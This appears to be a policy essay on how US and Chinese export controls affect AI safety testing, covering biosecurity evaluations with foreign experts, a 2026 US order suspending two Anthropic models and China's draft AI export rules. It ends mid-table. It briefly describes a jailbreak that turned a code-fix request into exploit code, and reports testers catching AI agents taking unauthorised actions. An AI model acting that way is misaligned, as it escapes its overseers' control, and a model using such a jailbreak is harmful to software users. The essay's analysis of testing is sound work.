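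After May 2019, American companies had to ask whether explaining a design in front of Huawei's engineers amounted to an export. A draft that only a standards body's members could read, or an answer given in an informal conversation, might not count as published. Some companies told their engineers to say less or stay away. The US government had not asked for this and did not want it, because a company that stops taking part loses its influence over a standard it may later have to follow.

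The Commerce Department published an advisory opinion in August 2019, but doubts continued. In June 2020 it issued a rule that let companies share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. The rule did not cover other companies on the Entity List, so an engineer who could discuss a design with Huawei might still need a licence if someone from a different listed company was in the room.

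In September 2022 the department extended the permission to everyone on the Entity List and added some software and encryption technology. It revised the provision again in July 2024. A company taking part no longer had to check whether each of the other participants was on the list, but it still had to check whether the technology qualified.

There seems to be no published count of how many American engineers stayed away or came back. The need for further rules in 2022 and 2024 suggests that the first one left a good deal of doubt, but it does not show how many engineers took part. Comparing attendance before and after June 2020 would not by itself show the rule's effect, because standards bodies had just moved their meetings online in the pandemic, which made attending much cheaper.

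The order in which the rules were issued allows a better test. If legal doubt was keeping American companies away, their attendance should have recovered after June 2020 in working groups where Huawei was the only listed company, but only after September 2022 in groups that also included other listed companies. Companies that stayed away for commercial reasons would not show this pattern. A researcher with access to the standards bodies' attendance records could check.

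IEEE and NeurIPS put their restrictions into written instructions that people could read, compare with the law and challenge. Chinese scientists had a strong reason to complain, and professional societies could complain on their behalf. Each organisation backed down within about a week of its restrictions becoming public. American companies decided privately how to act in standards meetings. Huawei had little reason to protest when a competitor fell silent, and the Commerce Department took 13 months to issue its first rule.

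An AI company that decides not to send a test result to a foreign evaluator is probably more like the companies missing from standards meetings than like NeurIPS, because the evaluator may never learn that the result exists. In that case, it cannot ask anyone to reconsider.

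## Testing AI models for weapons knowledge with foreign experts

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and many of the people best able to judge the answers are not American. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a company running such a test in good faith risks breaking US export law, even if everyone involved is in the United States.

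The tests matter more as the models improve. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks. Its paper *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that some newer models' lower scores can mislead, because developers have made those models refuse risky questions. On the questions they do answer, the best models are still improving. To measure a model's knowledge, testers need a version without those refusals, and that version's answers are more likely to contain information controlled by export law.

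### How a laboratory runs the tests

Evaluators divide weapon development into stages and check whether the model would give real help at each one. Some tests are short questions about facts and concepts. In others, the model must plan a long series of laboratory steps or work on a harmless organism that stands in for a dangerous one. Experts also hold long conversations with the model to judge whether it would make an attacker more skilful, and record how easily a user can get round its safeguards.

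*Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists at least ten such evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model. They included an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, and adversarial testing by experts from the consultancy Deloitte. The comparison lists none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

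Outside specialists who have done similar work are more likely to notice when a model's answer looks right but would fail in a laboratory. Foreign specialists have already helped with a related problem. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a paper in *Science*, with co-authors at American, Swiss and British institutions, that exposed and helped fix weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

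### When a model's answer counts as an export

Two sets of US rules apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control information needed to develop, produce or use listed items, including dangerous pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data about weapons, including biological agents designed or modified for military use.

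The State and Commerce Departments' rules both exclude public information, but the State Department's exclusion is narrower. It covers information released through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research that scientists ordinarily publish, while the Commerce Department also accepts open websites. Test materials often meet neither standard, because developers withhold dangerous results and keep questions secret so that later models cannot learn the answers in training. An updated comparison from the Future of Life Institute lists one unpublished set of questions on practical laboratory know-how.

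A model's answers are harder to classify because the model may have learned only from public text. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam and Schnabel argue that, under the law, information is classified by what it can do, regardless of who or what produced it. A model may combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published. An answer also doesn't become public just because anyone could have asked the same question, since only one user receives it.

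The Law Reform Institute, where both of them work, tested this on models from four American developers. Its staff and a former State Department classification expert asked plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without trying to bypass the safeguards. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it has kept the categories secret. The experiment shows that ordinary use can produce controlled information, but it does not measure how often this happens in biological evaluations.

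A separate legal question is whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, doubts that access alone "releases" any technology. A user never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

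That argument gives less protection in a weapons evaluation. The essay also mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might themselves be controlled technology. The user plainly receives those answers, and testers deliberately try to get the most dangerous ones.

### A British virologist under the two sets of rules

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco hires a virologist who is a British citizen and not a US permanent resident. She writes questions, reads the model's answers and discusses the results with American colleagues. Whether the laboratory needs permission depends on the step. The table would be the same for a Canadian.

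| Step in the evaluation | Permission needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She works from published journals | No | Both sets of rules exclude public information |
| She gets access to the model | Not normally | The Commerce Department has no standing licence requirement for this, though it can impose one by order |
| She sees unpublished production methods for most listed pathogens and toxins | No | The Commerce Department exempts Britain and Canada |
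| She sees such methods for either of two particular toxins | Yes | The Commerce Department requires a licence for every country |
| She sees technical data on an agent modified for military use | Yes | The State Department's exemptions for allies leave out biological agents |
| She sees a new answer that nobody has classified | Uncertain | It could fall under either set of rules, or neither |
| An American colleague gets the model to describe weapons work | Uncertain | The Commerce Department has not said whether this "assists" weapons development |

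Until December 2023, the Commerce Department required a licence to send any of the listed pathogens and toxins, or the related technology, to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed most of these requirements for exports to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. Two toxins still need a licence because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bureau's *Part 742*, as in force in April 2026, keeps this arrangement and treats technology for making many chemical-weapon ingredients the same way.

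The laboratory will usually need a Commerce licence to involve a specialist from outside the Australia Group. One exception covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or stopping the spread of weapons. It applies only to official use, so a government institute helping a company decide whether to release a product might not qualify.

The State Department's rules are stricter. They require permission before almost any foreign person sees controlled data, but it is less clear which of a model's answers contain such data. The department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* rewrote the category for chemical and biological agents in 2016 to describe the controlled items more precisely. Even so, according to Khawam and Schnabel, classifying technical information usually takes an expert hours. A tester can get dozens of new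 answers in that time. Nobody can classify an answer before the model has given it, so the laboratory, like the person in Calfee and Craswell's model, finds out where the limit was only after acting.

The last row of the table covers a separate Commerce rule that applies to Americans anywhere in the world. Without permission, they may not provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. An American tester who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon might worry about prison. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not apply to good-faith testing, and theirs is the stronger argument, since the work is meant to keep the information from attackers. But the Commerce Department has not confirmed this. A laboratory cannot avoid the problem by excluding the British virologist, because the rule applies to her American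 colleagues.

### Licences that take longer than the tests

Bloomfield and colleagues' main practical complaint is that a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their evaluations within weeks. They say a laboratory must then delay its model while competitors release theirs, limit the tests to US citizens and accept a worse evaluation, or go ahead without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties. One evaluation might need several licences from both agencies, for people of different nationalities. If the tests find a fault, the engineers who fix it may have to share controlled information again.

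Delay is a smaller problem for a laboratory that plans ahead. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreigners. Suppose testing lasts three weeks and a licence takes five. If the laboratory applies on the first day of testing, the virologist gets permission two weeks after the tests have ended. If it applies while the model is in training, or already holds an authorisation that covers her and the information, she can start on the first day. Planning ahead doesn't help when, after a surprising result, the laboratory needs an expert it hadn't thought to name.

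A laboratory could also divide the work. Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use to combine staff screening, training, restricted access and records of who used a system. Under such a plan, the virologist could do most of her job while Americans handled the restricted results. John Roth's project used a similar division, which failed when his Chinese student got access to the weekly reports. Dividing the work would also waste some of the virologist's expertise, because the answers she could not read might be the ones that most needed her judgement.

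Denied applications seem to be a smaller obstacle than delays. In 2021 the Commerce Department approved about 1,000 applications to send the listed pathogens, toxins and related technology to Australia Group countries and denied none. Those figures cover physical materials as well as information and predate most testing of this kind. They also exclude decisions by the State Department, whose rules are the bigger problem for the virologist.

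A laboratory might lose much of this work by obeying clear rules rather than by overcomplying. If it keeps a Canadian expert away from military data while it waits for a State Department licence, it is following the law. It would be overcomplying if it excluded her from the whole evaluation, because Commerce Department rules let her see most of the unpublished biology. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, but most deemed exports of this kind to Canada no longer need a Commerce licence. A manager who assumes that anything called an export is forbidden may exclude Canadians for no legal reason.

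Export controls also give developers a reason to test. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for the export. Khawam and Schnabel add that civil liability is strict, so the developer could still be liable even if the user tricked the model. A laboratory that skips testing to avoid violating export controls may still violate them when it releases the model.

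This incentive could also work against testing. A developer that finds controlled information in its model's answers and releases the model anyway will struggle to claim it didn't know, and knowledge mattered in Roth's conviction. A badly advised company might therefore prefer not to test. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

### The evidence that testing has suffered

There is no documented case of a laboratory cancelling or narrowing a weapons-related evaluation because of export controls. Bloomfield and colleagues describe what the rules could lead companies to do but do not name one that has done so.

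The best evidence from a developer is OpenAI's submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) had asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. Among many other requests, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the government to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He wanted the Commerce and State Departments to issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need them. Vetted staff could then work without a lengthy licensing process.

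In its submission, OpenAI asked for either permission or a statement that it needed none, which suggests that it was unsure what the law required as well as impatient with a strict rule. But the submission gives no example of a test that OpenAI lost or delayed. OpenAI was answering an invitation to complain about regulation, and in the same document it asked for immunity for child-safety testing and for liability protection for companies that work with the government's AI testing centre. Bloomfield and colleagues read the submission as a sign of "genuine operational challenges", but it is stronger evidence that OpenAI considered the rules a burden than that its tests got worse.

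Developers still test their models for weapons knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card*, published in April 2026, includes an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Foreigners were still taking part in this work in December 2025, when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that evaluation teams frequently included them. But a company could limit a test to Americans without this showing in its published list of tests and scores. Developers could show who was involved by reporting how many foreign specialists took part in each evaluation and which results they were not allowed to see.

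### Proposed guidance and exceptions

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to publish guidance for AI biosecurity evaluations. The guidance would explain which licences to use, including multiyear ones, and set guaranteed response times for applications. It would also confirm that good-faith testing needs no licence under the rule on Americans who assist weapons work. Confirming this would require little of the government and would address the clearest case of vagueness.

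They also propose a safe harbour, made up of a Commerce licence exception and a matching State Department exemption. Approved organisations could share controlled information with foreign specialists without applying each time. Conditions might include limits on which countries the specialists come from, staff screening, record-keeping and regular audits. Without such conditions, someone could pass on weapons information and call it an evaluation. The three would extend both measures to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, because laboratories usually run them alongside the biological ones.

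Neither agency appears to have done any of this by early December 2026. The Commerce Department has shown that it can tell people what they may keep doing. Its guidance on advanced chips said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise follow the rules could keep using the chips they had, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm also reported in October on a proposed rule to ease defence export controls, but the proposal does not change what a laboratory may do today.

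Guidance alone would help the American testers more than the British virologist. It could confirm that the testers' work is lawful and clarify which answers are controlled for the virologist's employer. But without an exemption, she would still need a licence to see military data, because the State Department's rule on that is already clear.

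## The June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models and testing in Britain

In 2025 lawyers warned that a single answer from an AI model might count as an export. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred their developer, Anthropic, from giving any foreign national access without a licence. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

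Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as versions of one underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and repair flaws before attackers do. Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June.

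### Three days from launch to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

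Accounts of the hours before the letter conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never said it considered Fable 5 a security threat. White House officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The two accounts are partly compatible, because a day of phone calls leaves little time to repair a safeguard. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks, in a report The Irish Times carried as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

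News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in California. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

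### The powers the letter cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department sends these letters privately and doesn't have to consult anyone first. It had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security, and a broader public rule often followed. The Anthropic letter was far broader than those because it covered every foreigner in the world.

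Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for citing that risk. But the firm found no precedent for using a rule about a few hostile countries to restrict people from all countries.

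It was also doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The Commerce Department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and all three were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The bill suggests that House members thought the department lacked this power.

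The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the running version as a deemed export.

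### The security case and the replies to it

The government had reasons for concern beyond Amazon's report. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Security agencies were also uneasy about who had already been given access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite The Washington Post, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

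Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had used what was essentially a request to fix some code to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls don't reach. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. According to CEPA (2026), a Washington policy institute, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown the research by Anthropic, agreed that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

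Anthropic and US officials disagreed about what a small gap in the safeguards implies. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests to leave a safety margin, and it argues that Amazon's technique got into that margin without reaching the dangerous abilities beyond it. Officials could reasonably fear that someone who had found one gap would find a bigger one, especially since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. But the same fear applies to other developers' models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. The government put no such controls on those models.

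The Commerce Department's own testers had approved Fable 5's launch, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, and this also complicates the government's case. Anthropic says the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The administration denied any connection, but its technical explanation does not explain well why it singled out one company.

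### The partial release and the withdrawal

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

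On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

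The withdrawal removed the restriction without clarifying the rule. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties had asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and whether other developers should expect similar letters (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the 30 June letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

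Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some programmers therefore lost lawful uses of the model they had before the order.

### Was the worldwide shutdown overcompliance?

The letter required a licence for foreigners, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers without trying to separate them by nationality. On a literal reading, this is overcompliance, because Anthropic gave up a lawful service for fear of also serving prohibited users.

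Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Suppose 1,000 people in the United States use Fable 5, and 50 of them are foreigners on work or student visas. Blocking foreign internet addresses would miss all 50. Asking users to declare their status would miss anyone who answered wrongly, and Anthropic might still have to pay because civil liability under the export rules is strict. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic may not know who is using it. Checking passports was possible, but it would have taken longer than 90 minutes.

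Vague wording therefore explains little of the first night's shutdown. The letter was clear about whom it covered, but Anthropic lacked the time and the means to distinguish those people from other users. Officials also seem to have wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether, since they had told Anthropic to fix it or withdraw it. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but doing so was within that demand.

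Anthropic's explanation is weaker for the following two weeks, at least for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June. Anthropic knew who these firms were, and an American software company could probably have confirmed within days which of its engineers were citizens or permanent residents. Yet Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations only after the government approved a list of them. The quoted parts of the first letter did not require a licence for an all-American team working in the United States, so these partners may have lost two weeks of lawful use. But Anthropic was negotiating almost daily to get the whole order lifted, and disputing the order's exact limits could have hurt Anthropic more than it helped.

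If remote use is not an export, as the department's older opinions suggest, Anthropic could lawfully have served foreigners too. Few companies would test that theory after a letter threatening prosecution. Instead, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its employees in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later.

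Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the day after the withdrawal. Unlike the banks that lose money on small charity transfers, it had a strong commercial reason to resume service, so it stopped being cautious once the threat was gone.

### Foreign staff, outside testers and security researchers

The order cut off some of the people who might have fixed the models' safeguards. Many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*), and Rozenshtein warned that controls on the models could keep out researchers the company needed for the repair. Anthropic still trained its new classifier within 18 days. It has not said how many safety researchers lost access or what work they had to put aside.

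Under the partial release, foreign staff could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, from 26 June. But the second letter did not mention Fable 5, so the licence requirement still applied to the version whose safeguards had caused the dispute. For four days, a British engineer at Anthropic could have used the more dangerous version but would still have needed permission to test the safer one.

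The order might have a longer-lasting effect on hiring and careers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are probably citizens or permanent residents by now, so such an order could affect only a smaller share. But the article also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models. A foreign safety researcher choosing between jobs in San Francisco and London could reasonably expect another order, even though the government withdrew this one.

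Outside testers lost access as well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order made no exception for AISI, and no report says whether it had tests under way on 12 June. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that because outside evaluators help developers find jailbreaks, they will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It adds that nobody has yet agreed how much access is enough.

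More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that it made software flaws harder to find and patch, but also that Anthropic's models were only a small advance on rival systems. The second argument weakens the first, since defenders who lost access to Fable 5 could use other models that were nearly as good. The loss was probably greater for Glasswing partners, because Mythos 5 could do defensive work that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. None of these sources measures how many flaws went unpatched.

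### Britain's request for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. TNW says British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work. Few can have depended on it heavily, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, was more concerned about defence and said national security now depended on AI capability.

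A general exemption for Britain would have been hard to use, because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners and so could not have identified British users either. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government was trying to deal with a safety problem, and that the order most likely covered foreigners simply because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If so, restoring British access would have left the safety problem unsolved.

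An exemption for AISI's own testers would have been much easier to apply. Anthropic already worked with them, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June showed that the Commerce Department could exempt named organisations. Anthropic described the organisations whose access it restored that day as American, and on 30 June it was still working to restore access for its international partners. Insiders had expected Trump to lift the order for everyone before he made a special arrangement for one country, and he did.

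### Mythos 5.1 and the request not to share models

Anthropic released an upgrade, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, again only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). AISI did not test it before launch. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld pre-launch access to a major model from the institute, and that comparable American organisations had received access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. The UK Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release just the previous week.

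On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release, but had now reversed that request. Reuters carried the story the next day (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters.

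The Reuters account does not include the date of the officials' request, so the request may or may not explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. If it came before 1 September, Anthropic may have been following it, and OpenAI must have handed over GPT-6 Astra before the request, obtained permission or declined to comply. If it came after 1 September, Anthropic had some other reason. A general shortage of time seems unlikely to be the reason, because American testers got the model.

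Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to follow such a request. In June it had promised to cooperate on protocols for future releases, and the Commerce Department could reimpose controls if it decided that Anthropic had broken that promise. The detailed terms are not public, so Anthropic may not have known whether giving an unreleased model to a foreign government would count as a breach. British officials suspected that Anthropic was doing what the administration wanted, but no one has published evidence of this.

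The missed test could matter because AISI had found serious problems before. In April it reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. American testing may therefore not have fully replaced AISI's, though the restricted release limited how many people were exposed to anything the testers missed.

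US officials have not publicly given a security reason for the request. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. US officials could see a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A security official might add that each extra tester could leak details of an unreleased model. The Cabinet Office responded that the risks cross borders and no country can tackle them alone. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI, concluded instead that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

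### How an informal request differs from a vague law

People can at least read a vague law and argue about what it means. Lutnick's letters gave Anthropic less guidance than a vague law would, but a company could still follow their wording and a customer could challenge it in court. No text of the request about AISI has become public.

| | Published regulation | Letter to one company | Informal request |
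|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Everyone | The company, unless someone leaks it | Nobody, if officials only speak |
| Exceptions | In the text | Through a licence or another letter | Whatever officials allow |
| Penalty | In the law | In the law and the letter | Unstated |
| Appeal | Usually to a court | Possibly to a court | None |
| How it ends | The government amends it | The government sends another letter | Officials change their minds |

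Without a written version of the request, a developer cannot tell what it covers. It might apply to a small upgrade as well as a new model, or to test results as well as access. An official could answer these questions by phone, but a different official might later give another answer. The safest response for the developer is to share nothing with AISI before release, which may be stricter than the officials intended.

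A government request can also be effective without legal force. On 26 June, while most of the order against Anthropic was still in place, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved, because officials had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, an executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat of a directive like the one against Anthropic makes the voluntary system coercive in practice. RUSI says that without a common standard each company must bargain with the government alone, and contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under published articles of law.

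As far as anyone has shown, no law barred developers from sharing models with AISI, so withholding one because of the request fits the definition of overcompliance. But vagueness was probably not the main cause. The administration wanted the sharing to stop, so a clearer request would have stopped it too. Britain needed US officials to change their minds, and they apparently had done so by October.

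Developers may remain cautious despite the reversal. The Telegraph reports that they can give AISI early access without angering the administration, but a compliance officer who wants written proof has only that report, unless officials also wrote to the companies privately. AISI could show whether its access recovered by publishing a dated list of the models it received before release.

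## China's 2026 export rules and exchange between safety researchers

China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, days after Washington reportedly dropped its objection to British testing. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the proposal as Announcement No. 48, together with controls on 17 technologies in biomedicine and solar power. Like American laboratories, a Chinese laboratory that wants foreigners to test its model now has to work out whether testing would involve exporting anything.

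Most of the announcement is a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. It would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft item by item, found no final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October.

One duty, registration, took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register it with the ministry. The duty applies when a Chinese owner transfers the technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and when a foreign party takes control of it. It also covers exports already under way on 16 October. On the form, the exporter must state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price.

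The ministry can also require registration in other situations by giving notice, much as the US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter. But registration is a lighter burden, and Token Runner stresses that it is not a licence.

Chinese state media made registration sound like a form of permission. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that two AI companies had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A cautious university lawyer might therefore wait for an official reply before letting a model leave the country. The two companies, at least, completed the process within a week.

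### Which models the draft restricts

Under the draft, a large model needs a licence if its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or if its abilities are "globally leading". Token Runner quotes these criteria from the annex.

A developer can calculate the first of these before training starts. A common approximation for the computing operations *C* is:

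*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. For example, a hypothetical model that uses 1 trillion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the limit. Anyone with the training records can check which side of the limit a model falls on.

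"Globally leading" is much harder to apply. The annex defines it as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Developers may disagree about which evaluations are mainstream, and each new model release can change the rankings. A model in ninth place stops meeting the test if two competitors overtake it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. An unreleased model may have no public ranking, and the foreign testers might be the first outsiders to find out how good it is.

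The rules on training data are also open to interpretation. The draft bans exports of models trained on China's "core data". According to the CCTV-linked post that Stan describes, it also restricts models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law uses these terms for data that matters to national security and other major public interests. A developer that trained a model on trillions of words from the internet may be unable to confirm that none of that text was important data.

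The ministry's spokesperson defended the draft in a question-and-answer text, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The spokesperson said that most items have specific technical thresholds and that the ministries had consulted major companies beforehand. The claim about thresholds is fair for computing power and parameters. But exporters have to judge for themselves whether they need to register, although they can ask the ministries for help. That judgment is easier for a company with a legal department than for a university research group.

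### Three ordinary acts of safety work

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has an unreleased model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which the draft would restrict. The laboratory has not used core data. It works with safety researchers in London and wants to let them test the model, tell them about a failure in the model's safeguards, and publish a paper with them. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson mentions safety testing, so most of the answers below are inferences from more general statements.

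| What the laboratory does | Registration now | Licence under the draft | Basis |
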